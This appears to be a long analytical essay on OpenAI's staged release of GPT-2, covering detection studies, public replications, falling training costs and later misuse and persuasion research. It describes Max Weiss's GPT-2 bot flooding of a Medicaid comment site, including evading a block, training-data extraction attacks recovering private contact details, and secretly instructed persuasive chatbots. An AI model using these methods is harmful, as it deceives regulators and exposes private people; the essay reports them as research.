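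The same study found that text generated with top-k sampling was the hardest for people to recognise as machine-written, but among the easier kinds for programs to recognise. An attacker who chose settings to fool human readers would therefore have made the text easier for software to detect.

OpenAI concluded that websites would need to combine detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as an account's posting speed, IP address and connections. Delip Rao had made a similar point about spam filters in February, and by November Solaiman and colleagues partly agreed, writing that platforms' reliance on metadata gave them "some reassurance" that better text generators alone would not enable major misuse. That was a considerable retreat from the February announcement, and it came from conversations with experts that OpenAI could have had beforehand.

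### Why a small step counted in favour of release

Most of OpenAI's November findings weighed against release. People found the text convincing, extremists could adapt the model, and detectors were not good enough. But OpenAI wrote that the Cornell credibility scores made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because the model seemed only slightly more credible than the 774M version.

This was a reasonable answer to the question OpenAI faced in November. Anyone could already download the 774M model, so withholding the full model could prevent only the additional harm that the full model made possible. A lab that ignored what was already public would keep withholding models after the reason for doing so had gone.

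In November, OpenAI compared the full model with the 774M model, and the full model was only slightly more convincing. But the 774M model was public because OpenAI had released it in August. Each release raised the baseline for judging the next one, which made that next release easier to justify. In May, OpenAI had instead compared the 355M model with the full model, whose greater danger made the 355M model look acceptable.

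Cornell's automated survey in October found only one significant increase in credibility from one model size to the next, between 355M and 774M. OpenAI had already released the 774M model two months earlier and could not undo that. In the same survey, the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355M model, which was also a significant difference. If OpenAI had waited until October to decide on both larger models together, these results would have been a reason to hesitate.

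Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss a large total increase. If ten models each scored 0.19 points above the last, a survey with 200 readers per model would probably find no significant difference between any two neighbours. A laboratory could then release all ten in turn on the ground that each added little, even though the tenth would score 1.7 points above the first, more than two and a half times the increase that was significant in October. To catch this, a laboratory has to compare each model with what the public had before the first release, or decide in advance how capable a model it is willing to publish. OpenAI did neither, and because Kreps and McCain did not include the 124M model in their surveys, nobody measured the total change from February to November.

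OpenAI also checked the models for bias. The researchers collected at least 100 continuations of each of several openings and found, for example, that the models usually made a "criminal" male and associated "God" with Christianity. They found no significant difference between the 774M and 1.5B models, except that the 1.5B model handled a language in a non-Latin script somewhat better. The results were useful information about both models, but they again supported releasing the larger one only because the smaller one was already public.

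OpenAI judged the full model's persuasiveness by the increase over the 774M version, but inferred its benefits from everything people had done with GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues list uses that include a program that completes computer code, a tool for writers and research on correcting grammar, and they take these as grounds to expect "similarly beneficial uses with larger models". If only the increase matters for harm, the same should hold for benefit, but OpenAI did not measure how much better the full model would be at completing code.

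Besides the credibility scores, OpenAI had two other reasons to publish. Other groups had larger models, and OpenAI wanted to complete the staged release. These reasons could have justified publication whatever Cornell found, so it is unclear how much the evidence contributed to the decision.

### What would have stopped the release

OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M version could stop the release. The November results show how hard it would have been for either to do so.

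Middlebury reported a finding that pointed towards danger, and OpenAI published it alongside the model. OpenAI's detector had an error rate at least 50 times higher than the accuracy OpenAI had called necessary in August would allow. OpenAI still released the full model, arguing that this would help researchers detect its output. If Cornell had found a large gap between the two biggest models, that would have been the most plausible reason for a delay, but OpenAI had not said how large a gap would be too large.

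The remaining kind of evidence is observed misuse. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that finding examples "in the wild" would affect the timing of OpenAI's decisions, which suggests that misuse would have delayed a release at most. Even a clear case would have been hard to interpret. If criminals were already getting what they needed from the 774M model, withholding the larger model, whose output readers found only slightly more credible, would not have hindered them much.

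This does not show that OpenAI had made up its mind beforehand, but nobody outside could have told whether its decision followed the evidence. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and said a principled way of doing so was urgently needed. A written commitment would have been a start, even if the numbers were arbitrary. For example, OpenAI could have promised in August to wait another six months if the full model scored half a point above the 774M version.

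### From believable text to harm

The Cornell surveys measured whether people found a story credible. To do harm, a story also has to reach people and affect what they think or do. Before the release, OpenAI and its partners had published nothing about that effect.

In a later experiment, published in November 2020, Kreps and colleagues tested whether GPT-2's news stories changed readers' views. They took articles about migrants from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News, and had the full GPT-2 write its own version of each from the first sentence. Readers saw either the original, GPT-2's version, or GPT-2's version with a warning that it might contain false or machine-written material. They trusted the stories that suited their politics, but none of the stories changed their views on immigration or their support for a wall on the Mexican border. The researchers concluded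 that a story can sound credible without persuading readers, at least on the subjects they had studied.

This is the most direct evidence against the fear that GPT-2 would manipulate opinion, but it is limited because the real articles apparently changed readers' views no more than the synthetic ones did. Most Americans had firm views on immigration, and one short article from any source was unlikely to change them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how little a single news story can do than of what GPT-2 can do.

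In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain themselves argued against the comforting interpretation, because propagandists often aren't trying to change anyone's mind. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread false material during the 2016 US election, was trying to harden opinions that people already held. A campaign might also try to produce so much noise that citizens stop listening. An experiment in which each person reads one article and then answers questions cannot detect either effect.

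Persuasion also became easier to demonstrate with a better model. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* describes a test in which survey respondents read short messages about sanctions on China and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, had written the messages, and people had selected the best ones. Some respondents changed their positions after reading them. These topics were less familiar than immigration, and the messages were selected and argued for a position, so model size alone does not explain the contrast with the GPT-2 experiment. The contrast fits Jack Clark's later view that OpenAI had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

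Eric Zelikman was most worried about faked grassroots support, which does not depend on persuading readers. To test this risk, researchers would have had to mix synthetic comments with real ones and see whether officials noticed the synthetic ones or gave them weight. OpenAI and its partners had published no such test by November 2019.

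## Could a delay work when others could copy the model?

Even strong evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous would not have justified withholding it if everyone who wanted to misuse it could build their own. Defenders of the decision accepted that withholding the model would hinder only people who could not train one themselves, and it could do so only until somebody published a copy. Counting in days from the announcement, the protection lasted for

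$$D=\min(t_{\text{copy}},\ t_{\text{release}})$$

where $t_{\text{copy}}$ is the day another group publishes an equivalent model and $t_{\text{release}}$ is the day OpenAI publishes its own. OpenAI chose the second date, but the first depended on strangers, some of them students.

### A copy in Munich

On 6 June 2019, Connor Leahy announced that he had trained a replication of the full GPT-2. He was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. His technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), describes a project of about 200 hours, most of them in April and May. He had never worked with transformers or TPUs, the processors Google designs for training AI. He spent €600 to €800 on collecting the data and testing his code.

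Leahy got the computing power, which was the expensive part, for free from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends processors to researchers. When he ran short, he told the staff, who usually gave him what he asked for. He ended up with about a week on a machine that he described as more powerful than OpenAI's.

Leahy said he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to", whereas OpenAI had wanted some confidence that a model was safe before publishing it. He had already released a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355M version, which he considered the largest public model of the GPT-2 type.

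A week later he changed his mind. By then he also knew that his copy was much worse than the original. With help from OpenAI, he had compared the two models' perplexity on three standard collections of text, and he gave the results in his *Addendum* (2019). Perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 9 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among nine words, so lower is better.

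| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the 124M version OpenAI had published on the first day. He had not noticed its limits earlier because of what he called rookie mistakes, including letting training texts mix with test texts.

His failure is some evidence that OpenAI's restrictions worked. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, but the paper left out training details that he had to guess. He also used a different method for adjusting the parameters, because OpenAI's needed more memory than his machine had. But the obstacle was probably temporary, since he believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

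Leahy gave two reasons against publishing his model, even though a stronger one was already online. Somebody might use his weights as a "shortcut" to train a better model with less computing power. Publishing would also undermine his "overall message", whatever the model's quality.

The shortcut is a minor worry, since anyone able to repair the model could probably have trained one, though it would have cost more. Leahy's other reason is more interesting because it does not depend on the model being dangerous. He wrote that exactly how powerful his model was did not matter much to the overall situation. Solaiman and colleagues record that he changed his mind after discussions with researchers, and he called the post explaining his decision *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He seems to have accepted something close to the rehearsal argument, that people should practise restraint on models that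 can do little harm. If so, he gave up his own release because of that argument, even though he was an outsider with no obligation to OpenAI.

### A copy at Brown

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, went ahead. On 22 August they published OpenGPT-2, a 1.5B model whose weights anyone could download. In their account of the work, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, explain how they assembled it largely from parts that other people had made public:

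1. They took the published code for Grover, the University of Washington's news generator, and changed its training objective to GPT-2's. They kept most of Grover's settings, which had already worked for a model of the same size, and so avoided much of the guesswork that had hurt Leahy.
2. They rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from Reddit links by much the same rule, adapting an existing public program for the purpose.
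3. They removed Wikipedia, text in other languages, near-duplicates and very short documents. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, which OpenAI had not described in detail.
4. To split the text into units, they used the encoder that OpenAI had released with its smaller models.

They estimated the cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided for free, as it had for Leahy. Slower training on less convenient machines would have cost much less. Jeremy Howard had calculated a range of $50,000 to $100,000 the day after the announcement, and their estimate falls within it.

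Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate. They reasoned that if two master's students with no experience of language modelling could replicate it, an "overwhelming number" of other people could too. Because their copy was not unique, and because language models were the best tool for recognising synthetic text, they thought it reasonable to publish the copy. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication.

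The first part of the argument is good but somewhat overstated. The two had no experience, but they worked at a university, two professors put their names to the post, and they had free computing and another team's tested settings. Gokaslan told WIRED that a high-school student could probably do the same with guidance. A spammer working alone might have had trouble getting that guidance and $50,000 of computing, although Leahy's experience suggests that Google did not examine applicants for free computing very closely.

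The two also argued that their copy of the full model could not be much more dangerous than what was already online. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published the 774M version with a report suggesting that it was about as good as the full model at writing fake news. In that August version of the report, Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI described cases in which the 774M model's texts were better than the full model's, but by November they had found the full model generally superior. The students could not have known this, and in the surveys the remaining difference was small.

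How closely OpenGPT-2 matched the original is less certain than the headlines implied. Gokaslan and colleagues reported "similar perplexities over most datasets", which would make their copy far better than Leahy's. Miles Brundage of OpenAI, relying on the same figures, told WIRED that the copy seemed slightly less powerful than GPT-2 and that nobody had had time to test it properly. The students' post includes only one sample, which continues the opening of OpenAI's tirade against recycling. It begins by attacking recycling, then suggests how companies could recycle more, and ends by inviting readers to join "the world's largest recycling network". OpenAI had needed 25 attempts to get its own version, so one inferior sample is weak evidence that the copy was a worse model.

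Before publishing, Gokaslan and Cohen tried to consult OpenAI by writing to the GPT-2 paper's lead author about their project, but they never heard back. An OpenAI spokesperson explained that he "gets a lot of email" and that the policy team had been watching a separate address advertised in OpenAI's posts. The students reached OpenAI only on the day of the release. They might well have published anyway, since they thought it was right, but OpenAI's delay depended partly on persuading people like them, and it missed the opportunity to try before that day.

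AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown project as a security case because a malicious person with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. But OpenAI had never expected to stop such people.

The dataset has stayed in use longer than the model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading OpenWebText, the students' substitute for OpenAI's data, almost 500,000 times a month. OpenAI had withheld its dataset along with the larger models, which led the students to build a public version that any later imitator could use.

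### Laboratories with larger models

Other competitors were faster and had more money than the students. In August, NVIDIA, which makes the processors that most laboratories use, trained a model of GPT-2's design with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original. NVIDIA did not publish the weights, so spammers could not use the model. But the training run showed that within six months of GPT-2's announcement, its size was no longer an obstacle for a large company.

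Salesforce, a business-software company, did publish its model, CTRL, in September. CTRL was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to direct, because a user could add a "control code" to make it write in the style of, say, a news story or a product review. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this made it easier to get text that would convince readers in a particular setting. CTRL was therefore arguably more useful than GPT-2 for some of the misuses that OpenAI had listed in February, and anyone could download it while OpenAI was still withholding its own model.

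Others had built copies without announcing them. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with "more than five groups who have replicated GPT‑2". WIRED understood this to mean unreleased full-scale copies. OpenAI did not name the groups. It explained in a footnote that the conversations were difficult because they concerned proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to ask.

The figure is a minimum because it leaves out anyone who did not talk to OpenAI. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". They also admitted that before February they had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, so OpenAI was deciding how long to wait without knowing how much of its lead remained.

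### How long the delay lasted

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. OpenGPT-2 had appeared on day 189.

| Date in 2019 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 0 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| 6 June | 112 | Leahy announces his copy |
| 13 June | 119 | Leahy decides not to publish it |
| 20 August | 187 | OpenAI publishes the 774M model |
| 22 August | 189 | Gokaslan and Cohen publish OpenGPT-2 |
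| 5 November | 264 | OpenAI publishes the full model |

By this count the delay worked for about six months. For the last 75 days a copy was public, so OpenAI was withholding only whatever advantage its own model had over that copy and, later, over CTRL and the largest Grover. OpenAI wanted to complete the staged release as a test case, which may have been worthwhile, but by then the delay could not stop anyone from getting a model of that size.

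Someone who thinks the 774M model was good enough for most misuse would say the protection ended on day 187, when OpenAI released that model, two days before the Brown students released their copy. The two days hardly matter, but on this view OpenAI ended the protection itself.

Zachary Lipton had predicted that others could build such a model in a month or two, and Howard had given a couple of months as a minimum. They were nearly right, as the Grover team had its own 1.5B model by late May, around day 100. From then on, at least one group outside OpenAI could have published a full-sized model and chose not to. The difficulty of the work therefore accounts for roughly the first half of the six months (189 days), and other people's restraint accounts for the second.

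### How far restraint spread

OpenAI pointed to this restraint as evidence that coordination was "difficult, but possible", and it could cite several cases. In May, Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, released a conversational program based on GPT-2 models. It discussed the ethics of the release and withheld the large version. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, announced a text generator called HAIM in August but published only a 345M variant. The Grover team held back its largest model until September, and Leahy never published his.

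This is more than OpenAI could have expected in February, when it had no agreement with any of these groups and much of the field was mocking it. For about three months, the groups with copies kept them in their laboratories, where spammers could not use them. That answers the objection that withholding the model was pointless because others could copy it.

OpenAI may deserve only part of the credit. Companies often keep models private to protect a product, and some of the five or more groups may never have intended to publish. Those that held back for safety based their size limit on what OpenAI had released. AI21 said its public variant was "equivalent in size" to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. A group that follows such a rule will publish a larger model as soon as someone else does, so OpenAI's own releases weakened the restraint it was asking for.

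Salesforce considered the risks of releasing its language model CTRL and still published it. Solaiman and colleagues write that the decision drew on a review process from the Partnership on AI, the same coalition OpenAI was working with to develop publication norms.

A delay also ends as soon as one group publishes, however many others hold back. Suppose each group with a copy has a 10% chance of publishing it within six months, and the groups decide independently. With six groups, the chance that all of them hold back is $0.9^6$, or about 53%. With twenty groups, it is 12%. Even a voluntary norm that persuaded nine groups in ten would therefore usually fail once copying became common. In practice, the decisions are not independent. When the Grover team published its largest model, it cited the similar models already available.

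Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review in August that she did not think staged release had been particularly useful for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might be an option for future projects. Her assessment is fair, though the first point is a little harsh, since restraint had added months of delay.

### Whether the announcement encouraged copying

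OpenAI asked for time while telling everyone what there was to copy. Almost immediately, readers began estimating what a copy would cost. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, sharemywin's post *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?* listed two expenses, collecting 8 million documents and training the network. A reply quoted an estimate of $2,048 an hour for 256 processors, followed by a correction to 32 processors. At the same hourly rate of $8 each, 32 processors would cost $256 an hour.

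OpenAI's refusal to release the model also gave people a reason to copy it. Gokaslan and colleagues began their post by noting that OpenAI had not released its largest model, and they wanted to show that withholding it did not work. They would not have had that reason if OpenAI had published the weights in February. Leahy set out to replicate GPT-2 specifically, which he could not have done if OpenAI had kept the model secret.

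But many groups would have built such models anyway. Language models had been growing for some time, and NVIDIA trained one much larger than GPT-2. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it might have delayed the students but done little to slow companies, and OpenAI thought Google might soon publish a similar model without discussing misuse. The announcement probably led to a public copy sooner, though nobody can say by how much, and it also persuaded some of those who had copies to withhold them.

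As a middle course, OpenAI could have announced its results and its concern without describing how it assembled the data or designed the network. Leahy's perplexity scores suggest how much worse an inexperienced imitator's model can be when a few details are missing. But outsiders were already complaining that they had too little information to check OpenAI's claims, and this would have left them with even less.

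### What a copy costs now

The price of entry has since almost disappeared. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, maintains nanochat, a public project for training small language models cheaply. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026), he estimates that OpenAI trained the full model on 32 TPUs for a week, at $8 an hour each:

$$32\times168\times\$8\approx\$43{,}000$$

Willison reported in *nanochat* (October 2025) that Karpathy's program could slightly outperform GPT-2 after 12 hours on a rented machine with eight NVIDIA processors, at about $24 an hour. By 31 January 2026, Karpathy had cut the time to 3.04 hours (Willison, 2026). RepoPilot, a site that describes code repositories, gives a record of 1.65 hours for 14 March.

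| | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| nanochat, October 2025 | 12 hours | $288 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| nanochat, March 2026 | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The last cost assumes that the machine still rented for $24 an hour. From 2019 to January 2026, the cost of training a model comparable to GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 600, or roughly 2.5 each year. Karpathy attributes the fall to better processors, software, training methods and data. Much of this improvement is public, and a laboratory can't influence it by withholding one model.

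Karpathy's model has a different design from GPT-2 and learned from different text. He counts it as equivalent because it gets a higher combined score on 22 tests, none of which measures how well a program writes fake reviews. But someone who wanted to commit fraud would not need an exact copy of GPT-2. Training a comparable model now takes less skill as well as less money, because Karpathy publishes a script that runs the whole process, including the data download. A student in 2026 can do it in an afternoon for the price of a textbook, whereas Leahy spent 200 hours on his attempt and did not quite succeed.

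At the average rate, the cost of training GPT-2 would have fallen by nearly half during the 264 days of the staged release. People with little money would have to wait longer to copy a more expensive model. If a model cost $100 million to train and that cost also fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would take a little over eight years to reach the $50,000 that Gokaslan and Cohen's copy cost, but a rival company with $100 million would not have to wait.

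## What happened after the full release

When OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The day before, the US agency that oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, had learned that GPT-2 had written more than half the comments in one of its public consultations.

Max Weiss, a student in Massachusetts, submitted machine-written comments in bulk to a government website to find out whether it would accept them and whether anyone could tell them from real ones. He told the agency what he had done and withdrew all the comments once the consultation had closed, so his demonstration does not contradict OpenAI's statement that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it did test faked grassroots support, the misuse that had most worried Eric Zelikman and that OpenAI and its partners had not tested.

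### A thousand comments on Medicaid

Idaho had asked for permission to attach work requirements to its Medicaid programme. Comments on such requests carry some legal weight, because the agency must consider relevant ones, and courts had blocked similar plans in three states where officials had not dealt with the objections. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, describes how he added his own:

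1. He downloaded 18,896 comments that people had sent about similar plans in 17 states, changed the names of places and governors to Idaho's, and used the result to fine-tune GPT-2.
2. The fine-tuned model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant.
3. A short program submitted these over four days, at random intervals. After 897 comments, the site stopped responding to his laptop, so he sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt without further trouble.

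The consultation received 1,810 comments, 55% of which were synthetic. Most of the synthetic comments opposed the plan, as most of the earlier comments had. Some made legal arguments, and others described invented experience, such as 35 years as a social worker in Idaho.

Weiss then recruited people online to judge a sample of the comments. He first gave them a short test with obvious cases, which 108 of 198 passed. Those 108 each judged 20 comments and were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged 69% of the synthetic comments and 67% of the real ones to be human writing. The opening test may have misled them a little, because Weiss chose obvious nonsense for its synthetic examples but had removed such nonsense from the comments he submitted. The participants also weren't agency staff, who read these comments for a living.

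Weiss used the 124M model, which OpenAI had published on the first day, so withholding the larger versions could not have stopped him. The full model would not have saved him much work either. His survey respondents spent about 13.5 seconds on each comment. At that speed, he would have needed about four hours to read the 1,081 comments he rejected, and even a perfect text generator could not have saved him more time than that. He kept his comments to between 75 and 100 words to leave less room for mistakes, and that length was enough, although a larger model might have let him send longer ones.

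Weiss put the cost of such an operation at less than $100. Flooding a regulator with comments was already cheap, though. In 2017, the US communications regulator received 22 million comments on net neutrality, and 96% of them showed signs of simple search-and-replace software. Those comments were identified afterwards by their shared wording, but Weiss's had no template to find, as Zelikman had predicted.

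The experiment showed that the website was easy to abuse. It could not show whether officials would have given the comments any weight, because Weiss told them the truth before they decided. He recommended CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, or a code sent to each commenter's phone or email address. Both would also work against text from a better model, since neither depends on how a comment is written. According to Wisconsin Watch (2023), the agency said it had added safeguards in response to his study but would not describe them.

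### Nonsense in scientific journals

Weiss was only pretending to be a fraudster, but three researchers found what appeared to be real fraud in computer-science journals. It is doubtful that GPT-2 played a part in it.

*Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) describes published papers in which strange near-synonyms replaced standard terms. "Artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness", and "random forest", a common statistical method, became "irregular timberland". One paper expanded CNN (convolutional neural network) as "Cable News Network". Many of these papers appeared in the Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, whose median time to accept a paper fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021.

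The researchers suspected that some papers contained text from a language model, so they ran the abstracts of the 389 papers that the journal had accepted in under 30 days through OpenAI's published detector for GPT-2 output. The detector scores each text from 0 to 1, and a high score means that the text is probably synthetic. They also tested several comparison groups.

| Abstracts | Number | Share scoring 0.9 or more |
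|---|---|---|
| Quickly accepted papers in the suspect journal | 389 | 81% |
| Earlier, more slowly accepted papers in the same journal | 50 | 16% |
| Papers from a mathematical society's journals | 50 | 0% |
| The same papers, translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Chinese abstracts translated into English | 50 | 36% |
| Elsevier papers from 2021, chosen at random | 139,236 | 3% |

The gap between 81% and 3% is very large, but it does not prove that anyone used GPT-2. The two rows on translation show that Google Translate alone raised the share from 0% to 20%, so the detector reacts to other machine-processed text. Cabanac and colleagues also found that a more likely source of the odd phrases was Spinbot, a free website that had been rewriting text for about ten years by replacing words with synonyms. When they entered the correct terms, it returned the tortured ones.

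If Spinbot was responsible, the case is better evidence about marginal risk than about GPT-2. People who wanted to fake papers already had a free tool, and editors accepted its prose even though it was much worse than GPT-2's. Delip Rao had argued in February 2019 that writing quality rarely holds back people who produce fake news, and this seems to have been largely true of fake papers too.

The case also shows how a weak detector can be useful. It gave one garbled introduction a score of only 1.5%, so it is unreliable for judging a single paper. Across hundreds of papers, though, it helped single out one of Elsevier's many journals, much as the Middlebury researchers had suggested for propaganda campaigns. Elsevier issued formal expressions of concern about six of the journal's special issues. In *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), Cabanac writes that his team now screens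 new scientific literature daily and has found thousands of papers with tortured phrases. The screening looks for the phrases themselves, which are easier to check than a detector's score.

### Text that GPT-2 had memorised

In February 2019, OpenAI said GPT-2 might have harmful uses that "we can't yet anticipate". In 2020, researchers found one that did not involve deception. With some effort, a user could get GPT-2 to repeat passages of its training text word for word, including people's addresses and telephone numbers.

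Experts had mostly thought that large models were unlikely to memorize their training texts. A model that had memorized them should predict them much better than new texts, and GPT-2 was only about 10% better. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that this figure is an average, which can hide a few memorized texts. They called a text "k-eidetic memorized" if the model can produce it from some prompt and it occurs in no more than k training documents. A low k is worrying because it means the model has memorized a rare text.

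To find such texts, they had the full model write 600,000 passages and then looked for suspicious ones. Their first idea was to pick those with the lowest perplexity, meaning the ones that GPT-2 found most predictable. This mostly turned up passages that repeated one phrase over and over. They needed text that GPT-2 found predictable but that was not predictable in itself, so they compared two measurements:

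$$\frac{\log(\text{GPT-2's perplexity on the text})}{\text{size of the text after compression}}$$

An ordinary compression program can shrink "I love you" repeated fifty times to almost nothing, but it can barely shrink a telephone number. A very low ratio means that GPT-2 predicts the text easily even though the program can't compress it much, probably because the text was in GPT-2's training data.

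Carlini and colleagues tried six measures of this kind on passages they had generated in three ways, and checked 100 passages from each of the 18 combinations. They searched for each passage online, and OpenAI compared the passages with its unpublished dataset. Of the 1,800 passages, 604 contained memorised text. The best combination found 67 in its 100. Most of the memorised text was harmless, such as news headlines and software licences, but 46 passages named private individuals and 32 included contact details, half of them for private people rather than businesses. The researchers also recovered a 1,450-line file from one fragment of computer code.

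The full version of GPT-2 memorised far more of its training data than the smallest version, which had 124M parameters. The researchers tested the models on a list of web addresses that appeared in a single training document, some of them many times. The full model reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none without extra hints. By one of the researchers' measures, the full model had memorised more than 18 times as much as the smallest.

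A staged release should be good at catching a risk like this, which grows steadily from one model to the next, but only if someone thinks to measure it. OpenAI had nine months and four model sizes to compare, but it compared them on credibility, bias and ease of detection instead.

The attack did little harm because GPT-2 had learned from public web pages, though the model retained some text that had since disappeared from them. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 for its public training data so that they could warn people who were training models on private emails or medical notes without exposing anyone's emails. The attack also works on closed models, since it needs only the model's output and the probabilities it assigns. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recounts how a later team extracted gigabytes of training text from several models and found a trick that made ChatGPT produce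 such text 150 times as often.

### A model that outsiders could examine

The memorisation study is a good example of what researchers gained from the release. Several of the researchers worked at Google and two at OpenAI, but others were at universities, and all could run the full model as often as they liked. They generated 600,000 passages, which would have been hard to request from a company that returned one text at a time. They also compared the full model with its smaller versions to check what it had really memorised.

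In one of their smaller experiments, the researchers typed "3.14159", and GPT-2 continued with the first 25 digits of π. When they typed "pi is 3.14159", it gave 799. The model had stored the digits, but the first prompt failed to bring them out. Someone testing a model for dangers could likewise underestimate it by trying only one prompt.

Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-2 using only its output text and the probabilities it assigned to words. Research into how a model produces its words requires access to its weights and intermediate calculations, which a company's online service keeps hidden. GPT-2 became a common subject for that research too, because anyone could download it and its smallest version runs on a laptop. Hugh Zhang had argued in 2019 that science would move faster if OpenAI published the model, and later research supported him on this point. But the benefit did not depend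 on publishing in February rather than November. The memorisation study appeared in December 2020, more than a year after the full release.

### The four misuses, seven years later

GPT-2 did little recorded harm, but it was an early and rather poor example of the technology, so its record does not settle whether OpenAI was right about the technology as a whole. OpenAI had named four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. By 2026, models could do the writing for all four. It is harder to establish how much harm has followed. The best recent experiments measure how much machine-written text can change what people think or do, which underlies all four misuses.

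Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models from several companies with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

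| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

This is a long way from GPT-2, whose news stories changed nobody's views on immigration in the experiment that Kreps and colleagues describe in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*. (A conversation is also a stronger treatment than an article, so the models do not deserve all the credit for the difference.)

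The models were more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. Across all the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people's views moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much that partner had got wrong. This is close to OpenAI's first worry, about misleading news, although the misleading text came in a chat rather than an article.

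When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found much less cause for concern. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it, and then secretly told it to argue with some of them about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), raising the subject only where this seemed natural. After eight weeks, those voters' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved other participants' attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a simple question of support or opposition, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage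 points, though the smaller one could easily be zero.

The two teams do not really disagree, because Velez and colleagues got a large effect too when they ran the kind of experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues had run. The puzzle is why persuasion worked so badly in ordinary use. Part of the answer is that it seldom happened. People rarely gave the chatbot an opening, and 40% of those in the secret group never saw universal basic income mentioned at all, even after the researchers had added economic news to encourage it. The average effect is roughly

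$$\text{average effect}=\text{share of people reached}\times\text{effect on each person reached}$$

Being in the secret group raised the share of people who encountered the intended arguments by 51 percentage points, and the researchers estimate that those people moved by 0.068. Multiplying the two gives the overall effect of 0.034. If a passing mention had worked as well as an open argument, the average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The rarity of the subject therefore halved the effect, and the weakness of a passing mention reduced it by a further factor of five.

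Timing accounts for some of that second factor. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while many people in the secret group had encountered the arguments weeks before. Among those who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect was 0.14, or two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

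The most important result for the 2019 dispute is that reaching readers was the main constraint, which supports Rao's side. A chatbot's owner has better access to readers than any spammer, yet the secret campaign barely worked. People in the secret group were also somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

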